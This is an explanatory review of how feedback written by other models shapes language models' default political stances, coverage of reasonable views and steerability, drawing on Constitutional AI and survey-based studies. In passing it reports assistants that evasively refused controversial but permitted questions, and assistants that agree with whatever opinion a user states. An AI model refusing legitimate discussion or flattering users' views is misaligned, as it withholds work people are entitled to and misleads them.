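# Default stances, coverage of views and steerability: three kinds of opinion diversity a language model can lose

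## How do a model's opinions come to depend on feedback from another model?

Large language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, first learn to predict text from a large collection of human writing. Developers then train them further on judgments about which answers are good. People once supplied nearly all of these judgments, but language models now supply many of them and also write most of the answers being judged. Training signal that comes from a model is called model-written feedback, and it can affect how an assistant handles questions on which people disagree.

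Suppose a teacher asks an assistant in thirty separate conversations whether voting should be compulsory, as it is in Australia. The assistant might say yes every time, even though the teacher's own class is evenly split. Someone else who asks for a survey of the arguments might get one that covers turnout and personal liberty but omits people whose religion forbids them to vote. A debating student who asks for the best case against compulsory voting might get a weak one, half of it rebuttals the student didn't ask for.

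These are three different faults. The teacher's complaint is about the assistant's default stance, the position it takes when nobody has asked for a particular view. The missing religious objection is a failure of coverage. The weak speech is a failure of steerability, the ability to represent a given view faithfully on request. Researchers call the corresponding good qualities distributional, Overton and steerable pluralism. An assistant could satisfy the debater and still disappoint the teacher, so it matters which quality a training method damages.

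### From text predictor to assistant

Training starts with a base model, which has learned only to predict text. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning for Model Training, and future directions with GRAPE* (Patel, 2025) explains the process from scratch. Given the words "The capital of Germany is", a base model will add "Berlin". Given a question, it may well add more questions, because its training text contains lists of them. On compulsory voting, it might continue with a pamphlet in favour, a letter to the editor against, or the rest of an exam paper. It has a range of likely continuations that depends heavily on the preceding wording, rather than anything much like a settled opinion.

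Post-training turns the pretrained model into an assistant. Developers usually begin by training it on example answers. The model is still learning to predict text, but from a much smaller and better collection of questions and answers, some of which may be refusals. Whoever writes the examples already has some influence over what the assistant will say about voting. But good examples are slow and expensive to write, and there is rarely a single correct example of qualities such as tone or politeness. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one.

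Developers collect comparisons between answers. A model answers the same prompt several times, with enough randomness in the sampling that the answers differ, and a judge picks the best one. Liu and colleagues give an example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on answers from many models. Someone asked who the South African president was. Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma", while GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change. The person preferred GPT-4's answer. Preference data consists of thousands of such records.

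Unlike that example, many comparisons don't involve a fact. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* describes preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, such as when someone must say which of two poems is better. Compulsory voting is mostly a question of this kind.

A reward model turns preference data into scores. In the usual formulation, the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, the probability that a judge prefers answer A to answer B depends only on the gap between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

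P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If the reward model gives two answers equal scores, it predicts a 50% chance that a judge will prefer either one. A gap of 1 raises the chance for the higher-scored answer to about 73%. Developers fit the reward model by finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. If 60% of judges prefer an answer that favours compulsory voting to one that opposes it, the fitted gap is about 0.4. The minority's votes make this gap smaller, but only if they reach the reward model. Coyne (2026) notes in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* that developers who collect several judgments of the same answers must choose whether to pass on the proportion of votes or only the winner. If they pass on only the winner, a 60–40 split and a 95–5 split produce the same label.

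The last step adjusts the assistant so that it produces higher-scoring answers. With nothing to hold it back, the assistant would drift towards whatever the reward model happens to overrate, so developers subtract a penalty for straying from the starting model. Training then maximises

average reward − β × (distance from the starting model)

where the distance is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. Beta sets the strength of the penalty, and a small beta lets the reward dominate. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the separate reward model and trains the assistant straight on the comparisons.

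### Three jobs for a model

A model can write the candidate answers, label which one is better, or criticise and rewrite an answer. Each job affects opinions at a different point in the process.

Writing the candidate answers is the oldest of these. In ordinary RLHF, people compare answers that a model wrote, so even "human" feedback depends partly on a model. If every candidate favours compulsory voting, even a fair-minded judge cannot reward the case against it. According to a textbook on RLHF published by Manning, outputs from stronger models have since largely replaced human-written answers as examples for the early stage of post-training, though human data still matters at the frontier of what models can do.

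A model can also do the labelling. The developer shows it a prompt and two answers, asks which is better by some criterion, and records the reply as if it had come from a person. In a variant, the model scores a single answer against a checklist, and the score serves directly as the reward. The standard name for these methods is reinforcement learning from AI feedback. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes it as replacing or supplementing human evaluations.

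A label's meaning changes when a model supplies it instead of a person. Coyne distinguishes three roles for human labels. A label can extend the developer's own judgment to cases the developer has no time for, provide evidence about some fact (including what a community thinks), or be an exercise of authority by people who stand in for the public. A model can clearly extend the developer's judgment, and perhaps it can provide evidence. It is hard to see how it could hold the authority, which on Coyne's account requires a random or representative selection of people. This might matter a good deal for a question about compulsory voting, though it hardly matters for arithmetic.

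A critic model reads an answer, writes down what is wrong with it and produces a better version, which is then used as training data. The critic needs a standard to judge answers by, which developers can provide as a set of written principles called a "constitution". A model that revises answers has more influence than a model that only labels them, because it can add a consideration that none of the candidate answers contained, or remove one.

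### Constitutional AI

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, combined all three jobs at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. They wanted to train an assistant, without any human labels of harm, to turn down harmful requests. They started with a model trained only for helpfulness, using human feedback, and gave it prompts that invited bad behaviour. One prompt asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommended an app. The researchers then told the same model to identify what was harmful in its answer and rewrite it. The new version called the hacking an invasion of privacy and advised against it. They generated four revisions per prompt, each guided by a principle drawn at random from a set of 16, and trained a base model on the revisions and ordinary helpful answers.

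Next, the newly trained model wrote two answers to each harmful prompt. The researchers gave a feedback model, typically a base model, a multiple-choice question asking which answer better fit a given principle, and used its probabilities for the two options as the label. This produced 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness, which they mixed with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, so a model supplied about 57% of the preference data.

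Under one of the principles, the feedback model picks the response that a "wise, ethical, polite and friendly person" would more likely give. Those words don't imply any position on voting, so on a contested question the feedback model would have to rely on its own training to infer what such a person thinks. Bai and colleagues said they had picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way for research, and thought a larger group of stakeholders should redevelop them.

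Some of their findings bear on variety. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%, and assistants trained on those labels gave more extreme responses. The researchers got better behaviour by limiting the probabilities to between 40% and 60%. Using more principles did not improve harmlessness scores, but it seemed to make the revisions more diverse, though the researchers did not measure this. Too much training could also make responses more uniform, with the assistant adding stock reassurance, such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for", to most of its replies to hostile prompts.

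The earlier assistant, trained on human labels, often refused to answer controversial questions because crowdworkers had rewarded evasive replies to harmful prompts. A refusal presents no views. The new assistant, trained with AI feedback, was almost never evasive. So human feedback is not a good neutral baseline, and a model's feedback can in principle make an assistant more willing to discuss a subject. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of switching from human to AI feedback. The new assistant's reinforcement learning also started from a model trained on the revised answers, while the old method started from a base model, and some of the new principles discouraged overreaction, which the old instructions to crowdworkers had not done. The researchers also did not measure how many views the new assistant's answers presented.

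### Current practice

Anthropic still uses this method and has expanded it. In an earlier public explanation, the company said it used its constitution at two points in training. It now uses a new constitution, published in January 2026, at various stages. The new document replaces a list of standalone principles with long explanations of the reasons behind them. Claude uses it to produce training data, including conversations, answers that fit the document's values and "rankings of possible responses", all of which can be used to train future Claude models. Because Claude both writes candidate responses and labels them, one model's judgments can pass to its successor.

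People still take part in the training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a model from July 2026, mentions both synthetic data from other models and workers who help through "preference selection". Its description of the training gives no proportions, so an outsider cannot tell how much Claude's handling of a political question depends on people's choices and how much on models' choices.

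### Why developers use it

Cost is a large part of the reason developers use feedback from models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) estimates that a preference label costs from $1 to more than $10 when a person provides it, and less than one cent when a model does. At those rates, the harmlessness comparisons for Constitutional AI would cost at least $180,000 from people and less than $2,000 from a model. *Autorubric* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a Google Gemini model scored answers to 402 prompts against expert-written checklists, with about seven criteria per prompt. The judging for all 50 training steps cost about $12. The number of test answers with a perfect score rose from 21 to 30 out of 81, although a check with a different judge was inconclusive. The prompts tested whether a model could follow complicated instructions, a task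 well suited to checklists.

Model feedback also makes it faster to change the objective, because the developer can edit the principles and rerun the labelling instead of collecting human labels all over again. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, links the wider switch to model feedback to the arrival of GPT-4-class models, which were good enough to do the labelling. Bai and colleagues also hoped to make the training objective easier to understand, since 16 principles are easier to read and interpret than tens of thousands of labels. They expected that people would need help to supervise systems whose abilities approach or exceed human abilities. They conceded that automating the judgments might obscure how decisions were made.

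Model feedback is also more consistent than human feedback. Human judges disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier judgments. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human data has more noise and less bias than model-written preference data. Noise is random error, so it tends to average out over many labels. Bias pushes labels in the same direction every time, so adding more labels reinforces it.

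When judges disagree about the boiling point of water, the disagreement is noise and developers are right to want less of it, but some disagreement about compulsory voting is opinion. Coyne similarly argues that checking labels by how well annotators agree makes sense when the labels should match a fact or a company's policy, but not when they should reflect the range of views in a population.

The rule of thumb leaves open which way the bias runs and whether it affects opinions at all. A judge that consistently favors one side could shift an assistant's default stance toward that side. If the judge consistently favored balanced surveys of the arguments, the same kind of training might improve coverage. In either case, the debating student's speech could get better or worse. There is also less evidence on this than the volume of research suggests, because most studies compare models before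 and after post-training as a whole. To isolate the effect of a model's feedback, an experimenter has to change only the source of the feedback. Which kind of diversity does feedback from a model erode: the spread of default stances, the coverage of reasonable views, or the ability to represent another view on request?

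## What are the three kinds of diversity, and can a model lose one and keep the others?

The names for the three qualities come from *Position* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for what pluralism could mean in an AI system. The paper defines each quality for a model M that gives a response y to a query x. The definitions don't depend on how M was trained, so they apply both to a model that learned from people's judgments and to one that learned from another model's.

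### Definitions

Coverage depends on a distinction between correct and reasonable answers. An answer is correct if someone could conclusively verify it, or if an overwhelming majority of people from different backgrounds would agree with it. For example, it is correct to say that Australia makes voting compulsory. An answer is reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. The question of whether other countries should copy Australia has several reasonable answers. Developers may also exclude some answers on other grounds, such as safety.

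The reasonable answers to x together make up the Overton window, W(x). Political scientists use the phrase for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model is Overton-pluralistic when its output is the whole window:

M(x) = W(x)

The output can be a set of separate answers or one answer that synthesises them. It must match the set of reasonable answers exactly, so a model fails if it adds an unreasonable answer or omits a reasonable one.

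An equation gives only a pass or a fail. Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, turned it into a fraction:

coverage = (views in W(x) that the answer represents) / (all views in W(x))

In their study, an answer represented a view if the people who held that view rated it at least 4 out of 5 on average for representing their perspective. They asked Americans whether the government should tighten gun control or protect broad gun rights, and found six distinct views. Suppose an answer represents only the call for stricter laws, which about 61% of participants supported, and a mixed position, which about 5% supported. Its coverage is two views out of six, or 0.33. If each view counts in proportion to its support, the same answer scores 0.66.

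The equal count is closer to the original definition, and it gives a small minority's view as much weight as the majority's. However, its score changes when a researcher splits one view into two. The weighted count is less sensitive to such splits, but it penalizes omissions very lightly, so an answer that gave only the majority view on guns would score 0.61.

To define steerability, Sorensen and colleagues add a set A of attributes that someone might want the model to reflect, such as a culture, a philosophical school or a particular value. The response M(x, a) must faithfully reflect the attribute a, meaning it is consistent with a or follows from it. If the debating student asks for a libertarian case against compulsory voting, x is the question about voting and a is libertarianism. A model is steerable only with respect to a given set A, so anyone who calls a model steerable needs to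 say towards which attributes.

Distributional pluralism adds a population G and requires the model to be as likely to give response y as the members of G are. For example, if 70% of the population holds an opinion, the model must express it 70% of the time (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*).

Sorensen and colleagues didn't think every model should have all three qualities. They recommended coverage for advice, where several competing judgments might encourage people to deliberate. But somebody has to decide which answers are reasonable, and a poor choice can create false balance. Coverage also needs long answers, so it suits multiple-choice questions poorly.

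Steerability suits people who want to customise a model, for example to draft text from a particular perspective or to simulate a conversation between people who disagree. Somebody has to decide which attributes are acceptable to steer towards. Broad attributes also invite stereotypes, because a label like "Catholic" covers people with many different opinions about voting. If the attribute is a whole population whose members disagree about a question, it isn't obvious what a faithful answer would be.

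Distributional pluralism is most useful when a model stands in for a population, as when a researcher tries out survey questions on a model before paying for human respondents. But the model then also repeats harmful opinions as often as people hold them. Developers must also decide whose opinions the model should match. Sorensen and colleagues raised this question about general assistants such as ChatGPT and had no answer. For many open-ended questions, no data exist on how often people give each response. Some developers don't want varied answers, for instance in customer support.

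The paper's experiments suggested that post-training reduces distributional pluralism. The effects of post-training on the other two kinds were much less certain. It might improve coverage if users prefer broad answers, and steerability needed further evaluation.

### Default stance and distributional pluralism

People often discuss default stances and distributional pluralism together, but only distributional pluralism has to be measured against a population. Suppose someone asks a model the question about compulsory voting a hundred times before a round of training and a hundred times after it, and the number of answers in favour rises from 60 to 95. These counts show, without an opinion poll, that the model's default has narrowed. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, falls from 0.97 bits to 0.29.

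Whether the model has become less distributionally pluralistic depends on the people in G. If G is a country that splits evenly on compulsory voting, the gap between the model and the public has grown from 10 percentage points to 45. If G is a country where 95% of people favour it, the same training has closed a gap of 35 points.

The match can also get worse while the spread stays the same. In a country where 80% of people favour a policy, a model whose answers shift from 80% in favour to 80% against goes from a perfect match to a very bad one, but the entropy of its answers doesn't change.

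A concentrated default is correct where people agree. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026), a survey of 70 works, makes this point and also warns that a wide spread of answers may reflect only a model's uncertainty rather than real disagreement among people. So if post-training makes a model's answers more uniform, we have to compare the answers before and after with human answers to the same question to know whether the model now represents people less well.

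### One answer or many

"Diversity" can refer to the range of views inside one answer or to the differences between repeated answers to the same question. Post-training can increase one while reducing the other.

In *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) compared Llama 2, a small base model from Meta, with Llama 2 Chat, the assistant built on it. They collected five answers from each model to each of 434 short questions on controversial topics, and had GPT-4 label every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". Most of the base model's answers took one side. The assistant answered "both" much more often, and its five answers to a question were more consistent. The overlap in wording between answers to the same question was 0.17 for the base model and 0.36 for the assistant, on a scale where 1 means the answers use the same words.

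Lake and colleagues read this as a loss of distributional pluralism and a gain in Overton pluralism. The gain is plausible, although "both" covers only two sides of a question and an Overton window can contain six views. The assistant also had much more room to mention different views, since its answers averaged 412 words, against 37 for the base model. For the loss, they compared the answers with one another and not with the opinions of any population, so they measured a narrower default rather than a loss of distributional pluralism. Their comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of model-written feedback.

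Repeated answers can have coverage as a set, even if each answer contains a single idea. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, measured this by collecting many human responses to a task and computing the share that were close in meaning to at least one model answer. They separately computed how many of the model's answers fell within the human range. In their example, the task is to think of uses for a rope. Four people suggest lassoing cattle, lassoing cows, making a swing and wearing the rope as a belt. The model suggests lassoing cattle, making a swing and using the rope as a lash. The model's answers cover three of the four human responses, because lassoing cattle and lassoing cows are nearly the same, and two of its three answers are in the human range.

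On the real version of this task, five models at two settings reached 35% of the human responses on average, while a fresh sample of people of the same size reached 89%. Yet 94% of the models' answers were within the human range, compared with 90% for the fresh sample. Almost every answer would have looked normal on its own, and the narrowness appeared only when the researchers compared many answers. These were creative tasks, and Yang and colleagues compared finished assistants with people, so the figures are not evidence about political opinions or about the source of the models' feedback. The distinction still applies to opinions, however. From here on, "coverage" on its own means coverage within one answer.

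### Four models and one question

Wu and Bodhwani illustrate the three kinds of pluralism with an invented question about whether a city should expand its car-free streets. Suppose 50% of residents want a broad expansion, 30% want one with exemptions, and 20% want to keep current car access. All three views are reasonable. Now consider four imaginary models.

The *survey model* sets out all three views in every answer, whatever the user asks for. The *sampling model* gives one view per answer, in the proportions 50, 30 and 20, unless a user requests a particular view, which it then argues well. The *one-sided model* always recommends broad expansion unless a user requests another view, which it also argues well. The *unresponsive model* gives one view per answer, in the same proportions as the sampling model, whatever the user requests.

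Total variation distance measures how far each model's default answers are from the opinions of residents. For each view, take the difference between the model's share and the residents' share, ignoring the sign, then add up the differences and halve the total:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σ |P(y) − Q(y)|

The result is the share of answers that would have to change for the two distributions to match. For the one-sided model it is ½ (0.5 + 0.3 + 0.2) = 0.5. Many studies use the Jensen-Shannon distance instead, which is also zero for identical distributions. With base-2 logarithms, that distance is 0.56 for the one-sided model.

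| Model | Total variation distance from residents | Coverage of one answer | Represents a view on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey model | 1 | 3/3 | No |
| Sampling model | 0 | 1/3 | Yes |
| One-sided model | 0.5 | 1/3 | Yes |
| Unresponsive model | 0 | 1/3 | No |

Each resident picked one view, while the survey model always summarizes all three. If that summary counts as a fourth kind of answer, the distance between the model's answers and the residents' is 1, the largest possible. A researcher could avoid this by forcing the model to choose one view, but the score would then describe choices that never appear in its ordinary answers. With either method, a model that tells its users about every view can do very badly on a test of distributional pluralism.

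Four models in the table show that losing one kind of diversity doesn't imply losing either of the others. The survey model has complete coverage, but it doesn't match the residents and can't be steered. The sampling model has poor coverage but does well on the other two measures. The one-sided model doesn't match the residents but can be steered, while the unresponsive model matches them but can't be steered.

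It's a little harder to show that each loss can occur alone. The sampling model has lost only coverage. If the survey model could also write one-sided speeches on request, it would have lost only distributional pluralism. To lose only steerability, a model would have to both match the residents' split of opinion and cover every view, and Sorensen and colleagues suspected that these two goals may conflict. They do conflict if an answer must give either one view or all of them. But a model could set out all three views and then say which it favours, choosing broad expansion in 50% of its answers, exemptions in 30% and current access in 20%. If it did this whatever the user requested, it would have full coverage, its recommendations would match the residents exactly, and it would lack only steerability. So the conflict depends partly on whether a researcher counts whole answers or only the recommendations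 at the end.

The distance can also be small when a model has lost a view entirely. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 70% of a group choose one answer, 20% a second and 10% a third, while a model gives them 70%, 30% and 0% of the time. The total variation distance is only 0.1, even though the model never gives the third answer. A model that gives the answers 60%, 30% and 10% of the time is also at a distance of 0.1, but it has kept all three. Wu and Bodhwani therefore recommend checking the less common answers separately.

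Some of these combinations occur in real models. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi (2025), in *POW*, had 27 models write short essays on the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, which places people on an economic scale and a social scale. The models wrote first with no assigned role and then in eight roles with extreme political positions. Another model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, rated the stance of each essay. Azzopardi and Moshfeghi call the area that a model's positions span its "Overton window". Unlike the Overton window W(x), theirs describes what a model will argue when told to, so it is closer to steerability than to coverage.

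By default, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V2 both landed near the centre, within 0.1 points of each other on the economic scale and 0.6 on the social scale. In their assigned roles, GPT-4's essays spanned 45% of the available area, and DeepSeek-V2's spanned less than 6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was well to the left by default and had the largest span, at 67%. A model's default position is evidently a poor guide to what it will argue on request. The test doesn't show how good the arguments were, or whether a model with a small span was unwilling or unable to go further. It also compares finished models from different companies, and those models differ in far more than the source of their feedback.

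A model's answers can also be politically neutral without covering many views, or the reverse. In Poole-Dayan and colleagues' data on seven models and 15 political questions, models with higher coverage tended to look more slanted to human raters (a correlation of −0.41 between coverage and neutrality). Seven models are far too few to establish that broad answers look slanted in general, but the result does count against treating neutrality as a substitute for coverage. A bland centrist answer can offend nobody while leaving out most of what people think. In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) draw on both of these studies to argue that researchers should separately measure a model's central position, the width of its outputs and its coverage of opposing sides.

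### Whose opinions are the standard?

The car-free streets example assumed that the models should be compared with the city's residents. Wu and Bodhwani treat the choice of reference population as a second layer of the taxonomy. The first layer is the goal, which can be coverage, steerability or distributional pluralism. The reference population can be a whole population, a country or region, or a subgroup such as women or people under 30. A claim about pluralism is incomplete unless it specifies both the goal and the reference population.

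Whether a model appears to match people's opinions can depend on whether we compare them across the whole population or within each group. Suppose a population consists of two groups of equal size, and 80% of the first group and 20% of the second favour compulsory voting. A model answers as members of each group and gets them backwards, with 20% in favour for the first group and 80% for the second. Across the whole population, both the people and the model are 50% in favour, so the total variation distance between them is zero. Within each group the distance is 0.6, and when asked to speak for the first group, the model gives that group's minority opinion four times out of five. Wu and Bodhwani offer this as a mathematical possibility and don't claim to have found such a model.

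The example also shows where steerability and distributional pluralism overlap. When the attribute is a group of people, a faithful answer could be the group's most common opinion or its whole range of opinions. Zhao, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Group Alignment-Induced Sycophancy*, chose the most common opinion. They trained models to answer as 13 American demographic groups and scored each model by how often its preferred stance matched the most common answer among the group's survey respondents. They state that they make no claim about the spread of opinion within a group. If a group splits 45–30–25 on a question, a model that always gives the most common answer gets a perfect score, even though 55% of the group chose a different one.

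As a side effect, this kind of training also changed how far the models went along with users on prompts unrelated to the group, and the changes differed from group to group. In this study, a model wrote the candidate answers, and people's survey responses determined which one counted as better. Zhao and colleagues didn't vary the source of the answers or the preferences, so their results are only indirect evidence about model-written feedback.

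Coverage also depends on the reference population, because whether an answer is reasonable can depend on how many people agree with it. A view with wide support in Australia might have almost none in the United States, so the range of reasonable answers to the same question would differ between the two countries. Researchers have barely studied this. Of the 70 works that Wu and Bodhwani reviewed, 29 stated both a goal and a human standard clearly enough to classify. Those 29 yielded 18 entries for distributional pluralism, 16 for steerability and four for coverage, and all four coverage entries used the whole population as the standard. The review found no eligible study of which views an answer leaves out by the standards of a particular country or subgroup. It covers only work that met its search rules, but the imbalance suggests that there will be less evidence about coverage than about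 the other two.

### What each loss costs a user

A one-sided default is hard for any single user to notice. A resident who asks once about car-free streets can hardly tell from the answer whether the model always recommends broad expansion or happened to do so this time. The harm is mostly collective, because the model nudges everyone who asks in the same direction. Sorensen and colleagues cite evidence that opinionated advice from a model affects its users' later judgments. A one-sided default also directly misleads anyone who uses the model as a stand-in for the public. A council that tested its plans on such a model would conclude that the whole city wanted fewer cars.

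Restoring the right proportions would help the council a lot, but it would do very little for an individual resident. Even a resident who asked the sampling model the question three times would have about a 51% chance of never seeing the view that 20% of residents hold.

Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka (2026), in *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair*, take this objection further by describing an assistant that adapts to whatever opinion each user expresses. If the teacher's class is evenly split on compulsory voting, and every student tells the assistant what they think before asking about it, the assistant agrees with each of them. Its answers split evenly, as the class does, but no student hears an objection. Vishwarupe and colleagues conclude that pluralism also requires visible disagreement within each conversation.

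They aim this criticism at all three kinds of pluralism, but it is much stronger against the distributional kind. An answer that sets out the whole window shows every view in it to each student who reads it. But a model may stop giving such answers once it has been told what the student believes. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (2026) compares models' answers with people's claims in real online discussions, and reports that coverage systematically falls when a user's belief is revealed. A model could therefore score well on neutrally worded test questions and still leave out opposing views for users who have already made up their minds.

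A loss of steerability mainly hurts people who know what they want, such as the debating student or a campaigner who wants to hear the other side's best case before a public meeting. Sorensen and colleagues worry particularly about people who don't share the values built into a model, since a model that can't move away from those values may be of little use to them. Good coverage doesn't solve the problem, because two sentences on the libertarian objection in a balanced summary can't replace a speech. But steerability also carries a risk. Ziems and colleagues warn that models personalised to their users' values could become echo chambers that repeat people's own beliefs back to them.

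Ziems and colleagues also point out that any method of this kind must define which views are acceptable, and so may silence people outside the mainstream. A view outside W(x) doesn't count as missing, so a model can have perfect coverage and never mention it. People who hold such a view may have to ask the model to express it, which works only if the developer allows it.

By contrast, the user who suffers most from poor coverage can't easily notice it, because they have never heard the missing arguments. Someone who doesn't know that some religions forbid their members to vote has no reason to ask for the religious case against compulsory voting. A steerable model might present that case very well, but the user has to supply the attribute a. Wu and Bodhwani note that tests of fixed questions and answers can't establish whether users can discover alternative views, and that researchers would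 have to study people interacting with a model to find out. A user can ask what other people think without naming a view, but that is a request for coverage, and a steerable but narrow model may answer it with the same few views as before.

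## Do a model's default answers become narrower than the opinions of people?

Researchers measure default stances by looking at the probabilities a model gives to each option of a survey question, or by having the model write about the same issue hundreds of times and classifying the stance of each text. The first method is older and takes less computation, but the second is closer to how people use an assistant.

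### Reading opinions from probabilities

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and it assigns a probability to every possible next token before picking one. If the prompt is a multiple-choice question, the next token should be the letter of an answer. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took only the probabilities of the answer letters and rescaled them to add up to 100%. They counted refusals separately. A single query gives a distribution of answers, which researchers can compare with the percentages in an opinion poll.

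Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, compared an Anthropic assistant's answers with people's on 2,556 questions from two international surveys. One question was whether a good democracy or a strong economy was more important. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83% of Russians surveyed chose it.

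Suppose these were the only two options. The model's distribution P is then 1.35% and 98.65%, and the American distribution Q is 41.2% and 58.8%. The model's entropy is 0.10 bits. The Americans' entropy is 0.98 bits, close to the maximum of 1 for two options. To find the Jensen-Shannon distance, first average the two distributions, which gives M = 21.3% and 78.7%. Then use the Kullback-Leibler divergence to measure how far P and Q each are from M:

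KL(P‖M) = Σ P(y) log₂(P(y) / M(y))

This comes to 0.267 for the model and 0.145 for the Americans. The distance is the square root of their average:

√(½ × 0.267 + ½ × 0.145) = 0.45

The largest possible distance with base-2 logarithms is 1, so 0.45 is a poor match. But a model with no information about politics that gave each option 50% would score 0.08, because Americans are fairly evenly split. A small distance is therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what the public thinks.

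The distance also does not depend on the order of the options. If everyone in a poll answers "a great deal", a model that always answers "a fair amount" is as far from the public as one that always answers "not at all". Santurkar and colleagues avoided this by using the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far answers would have to move along the scale for the two distributions to match.

### Base models and assistants on the same surveys

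Santurkar and colleagues asked nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs 1,498 questions from American polls and compared the answers with those of the US public and 60 groups within it. Every group resembled the public more than any model did. OpenAI's text-davinci-003, trained with human feedback, typically put more than 99% of its probability on one option. For example, its answers implied that over 99% of people approved of Joe Biden. On contentious topics, it came close to the most common answer among liberals and moderates but didn't reflect the disagreement within those groups. AI21's post-trained model, however, behaved much like the base models.

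Durmus and colleagues tested an assistant that Anthropic had trained partly with Constitutional AI, which makes their results more relevant to model-written feedback. The assistant too was very confident on some questions that divided people. They did not test a version trained without a model's feedback, so the narrowness could have come from any part of the training. They were surprised to find that the amount of reinforcement learning from human feedback had no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled.

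Sorensen and colleagues then compared base models directly with the assistants built on them. They used the 741 questions from the international surveys that both Americans and Japanese had answered, along with a personality test of 120 questions that about 600,000 people had taken. A base model may respond to a question with something other than an answer, so each prompt began with a few example questions and answers. The researchers ran every question five times with randomly chosen example answers, and averaged the probabilities. Their results for Llama 2, Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT-3 give the Jensen-Shannon distance from people before and after post-training:

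| Model | Japan | US | Germany | Personality test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.47 → 0.57 | 0.43 → 0.56 | 0.46 → 0.57 | 0.37 → 0.51 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.40 → 0.55 | 0.37 → 0.53 | 0.39 → 0.55 | 0.42 → 0.46 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.33 → 0.51 | 0.36 → 0.52 | 0.35 → 0.51 | 0.29 → 0.56 |
| GPT-3 | 0.42 → 0.43 | 0.40 → 0.42 | 0.40 → 0.49 | 0.60 → 0.44 |

The distance grew in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The exception was GPT-3 on the personality test, where the assistant was closer to people than the base model was. Sorensen and colleagues advised caution about all the GPT-3 results, because OpenAI had withdrawn its original models and they could not confirm that the two they tested were a before-and-after pair.

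The base models weren't especially good matches either. Every base model was further from each country's answers than the Japanese and American answers were from each other (0.26). The base models' answers were more varied than people's, while the assistants' were less varied. On the survey questions, average entropy was 0.96 to 0.99 for people, depending on the country, 1.19 to 1.40 for the base models in the table, and 0.51 to 0.81 for the assistants. Part of the base models' variety may have come from uninformed guessing, which can score well, as the 50–50 example shows.

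Sorensen and colleagues partly addressed this with a second test, in which they shuffled each model's probabilities among the answer options. Shuffling keeps the spread the same but removes any information about which answers are popular. It raised the distance from Americans' answers from 0.36 to 0.45 for the base version of Gemma, so the original probabilities had contained some information about American opinion. The distance rose by the same amount for the assistant version, from 0.52 to 0.61. For the larger Llama 2 model, the increase was 0.14 both before and after post-training. This suggests that post-training concentrated these models' answers without removing much of the information about which ones were popular.

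The experiment tests post-training as a whole, so it gives only indirect evidence about model-written feedback. Sorensen and colleagues list the Llama 2 assistants as trained with human feedback. If that is correct, defaults can narrow even when people supply the preference labels, so a narrow default in a model trained on AI feedback can't automatically be attributed to that feedback.

### What models write when there are no options to choose from

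People rarely ask an assistant for its opinion by giving it multiple-choice options, so Röttger, Hinck and colleagues (2025) built *IssueBench* from real requests for writing help. They took 212 political issues and 3,916 templates from users' conversations with chatbots, keeping the original spelling. One template is a request for "a very bad and chaotic rap" about the issue. They ran 1,000 of the templates on eight models, sampling five responses to each prompt. Another model sorted the responses into six categories: only in favour, mostly in favour, neutral, mostly against, only against, and refusal. It sometimes confused "only" with "mostly", but almost never mistook one side for the other.

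Every model put at least half of its responses into a single category on more than 70% of the neutrally worded issues. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, did so on 180 of the 212. These include issues such as domestic violence and the Holocaust, where nobody wants a range of stances. The model was reliably neutral on 69 of the 180 and reliably favoured or opposed the other 111, some of which divide the public, such as gender-inclusive language.

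Röttger and colleagues compared the models' responses on 20 issues with the votes of Democrats and Republicans on a political website. They scored positions on each issue from −1 (all against) to +1 (all in favour). Democrats were almost evenly split on the death penalty, at −0.04, while the four models scored between −0.51 and −0.47. On half of the issues, the models were more extreme than either party's voters. So a model's free text can be more one-sided than the party it most resembles. The comparison is rough because the voters were volunteers who had to answer yes or no, while the models could write something neutral.

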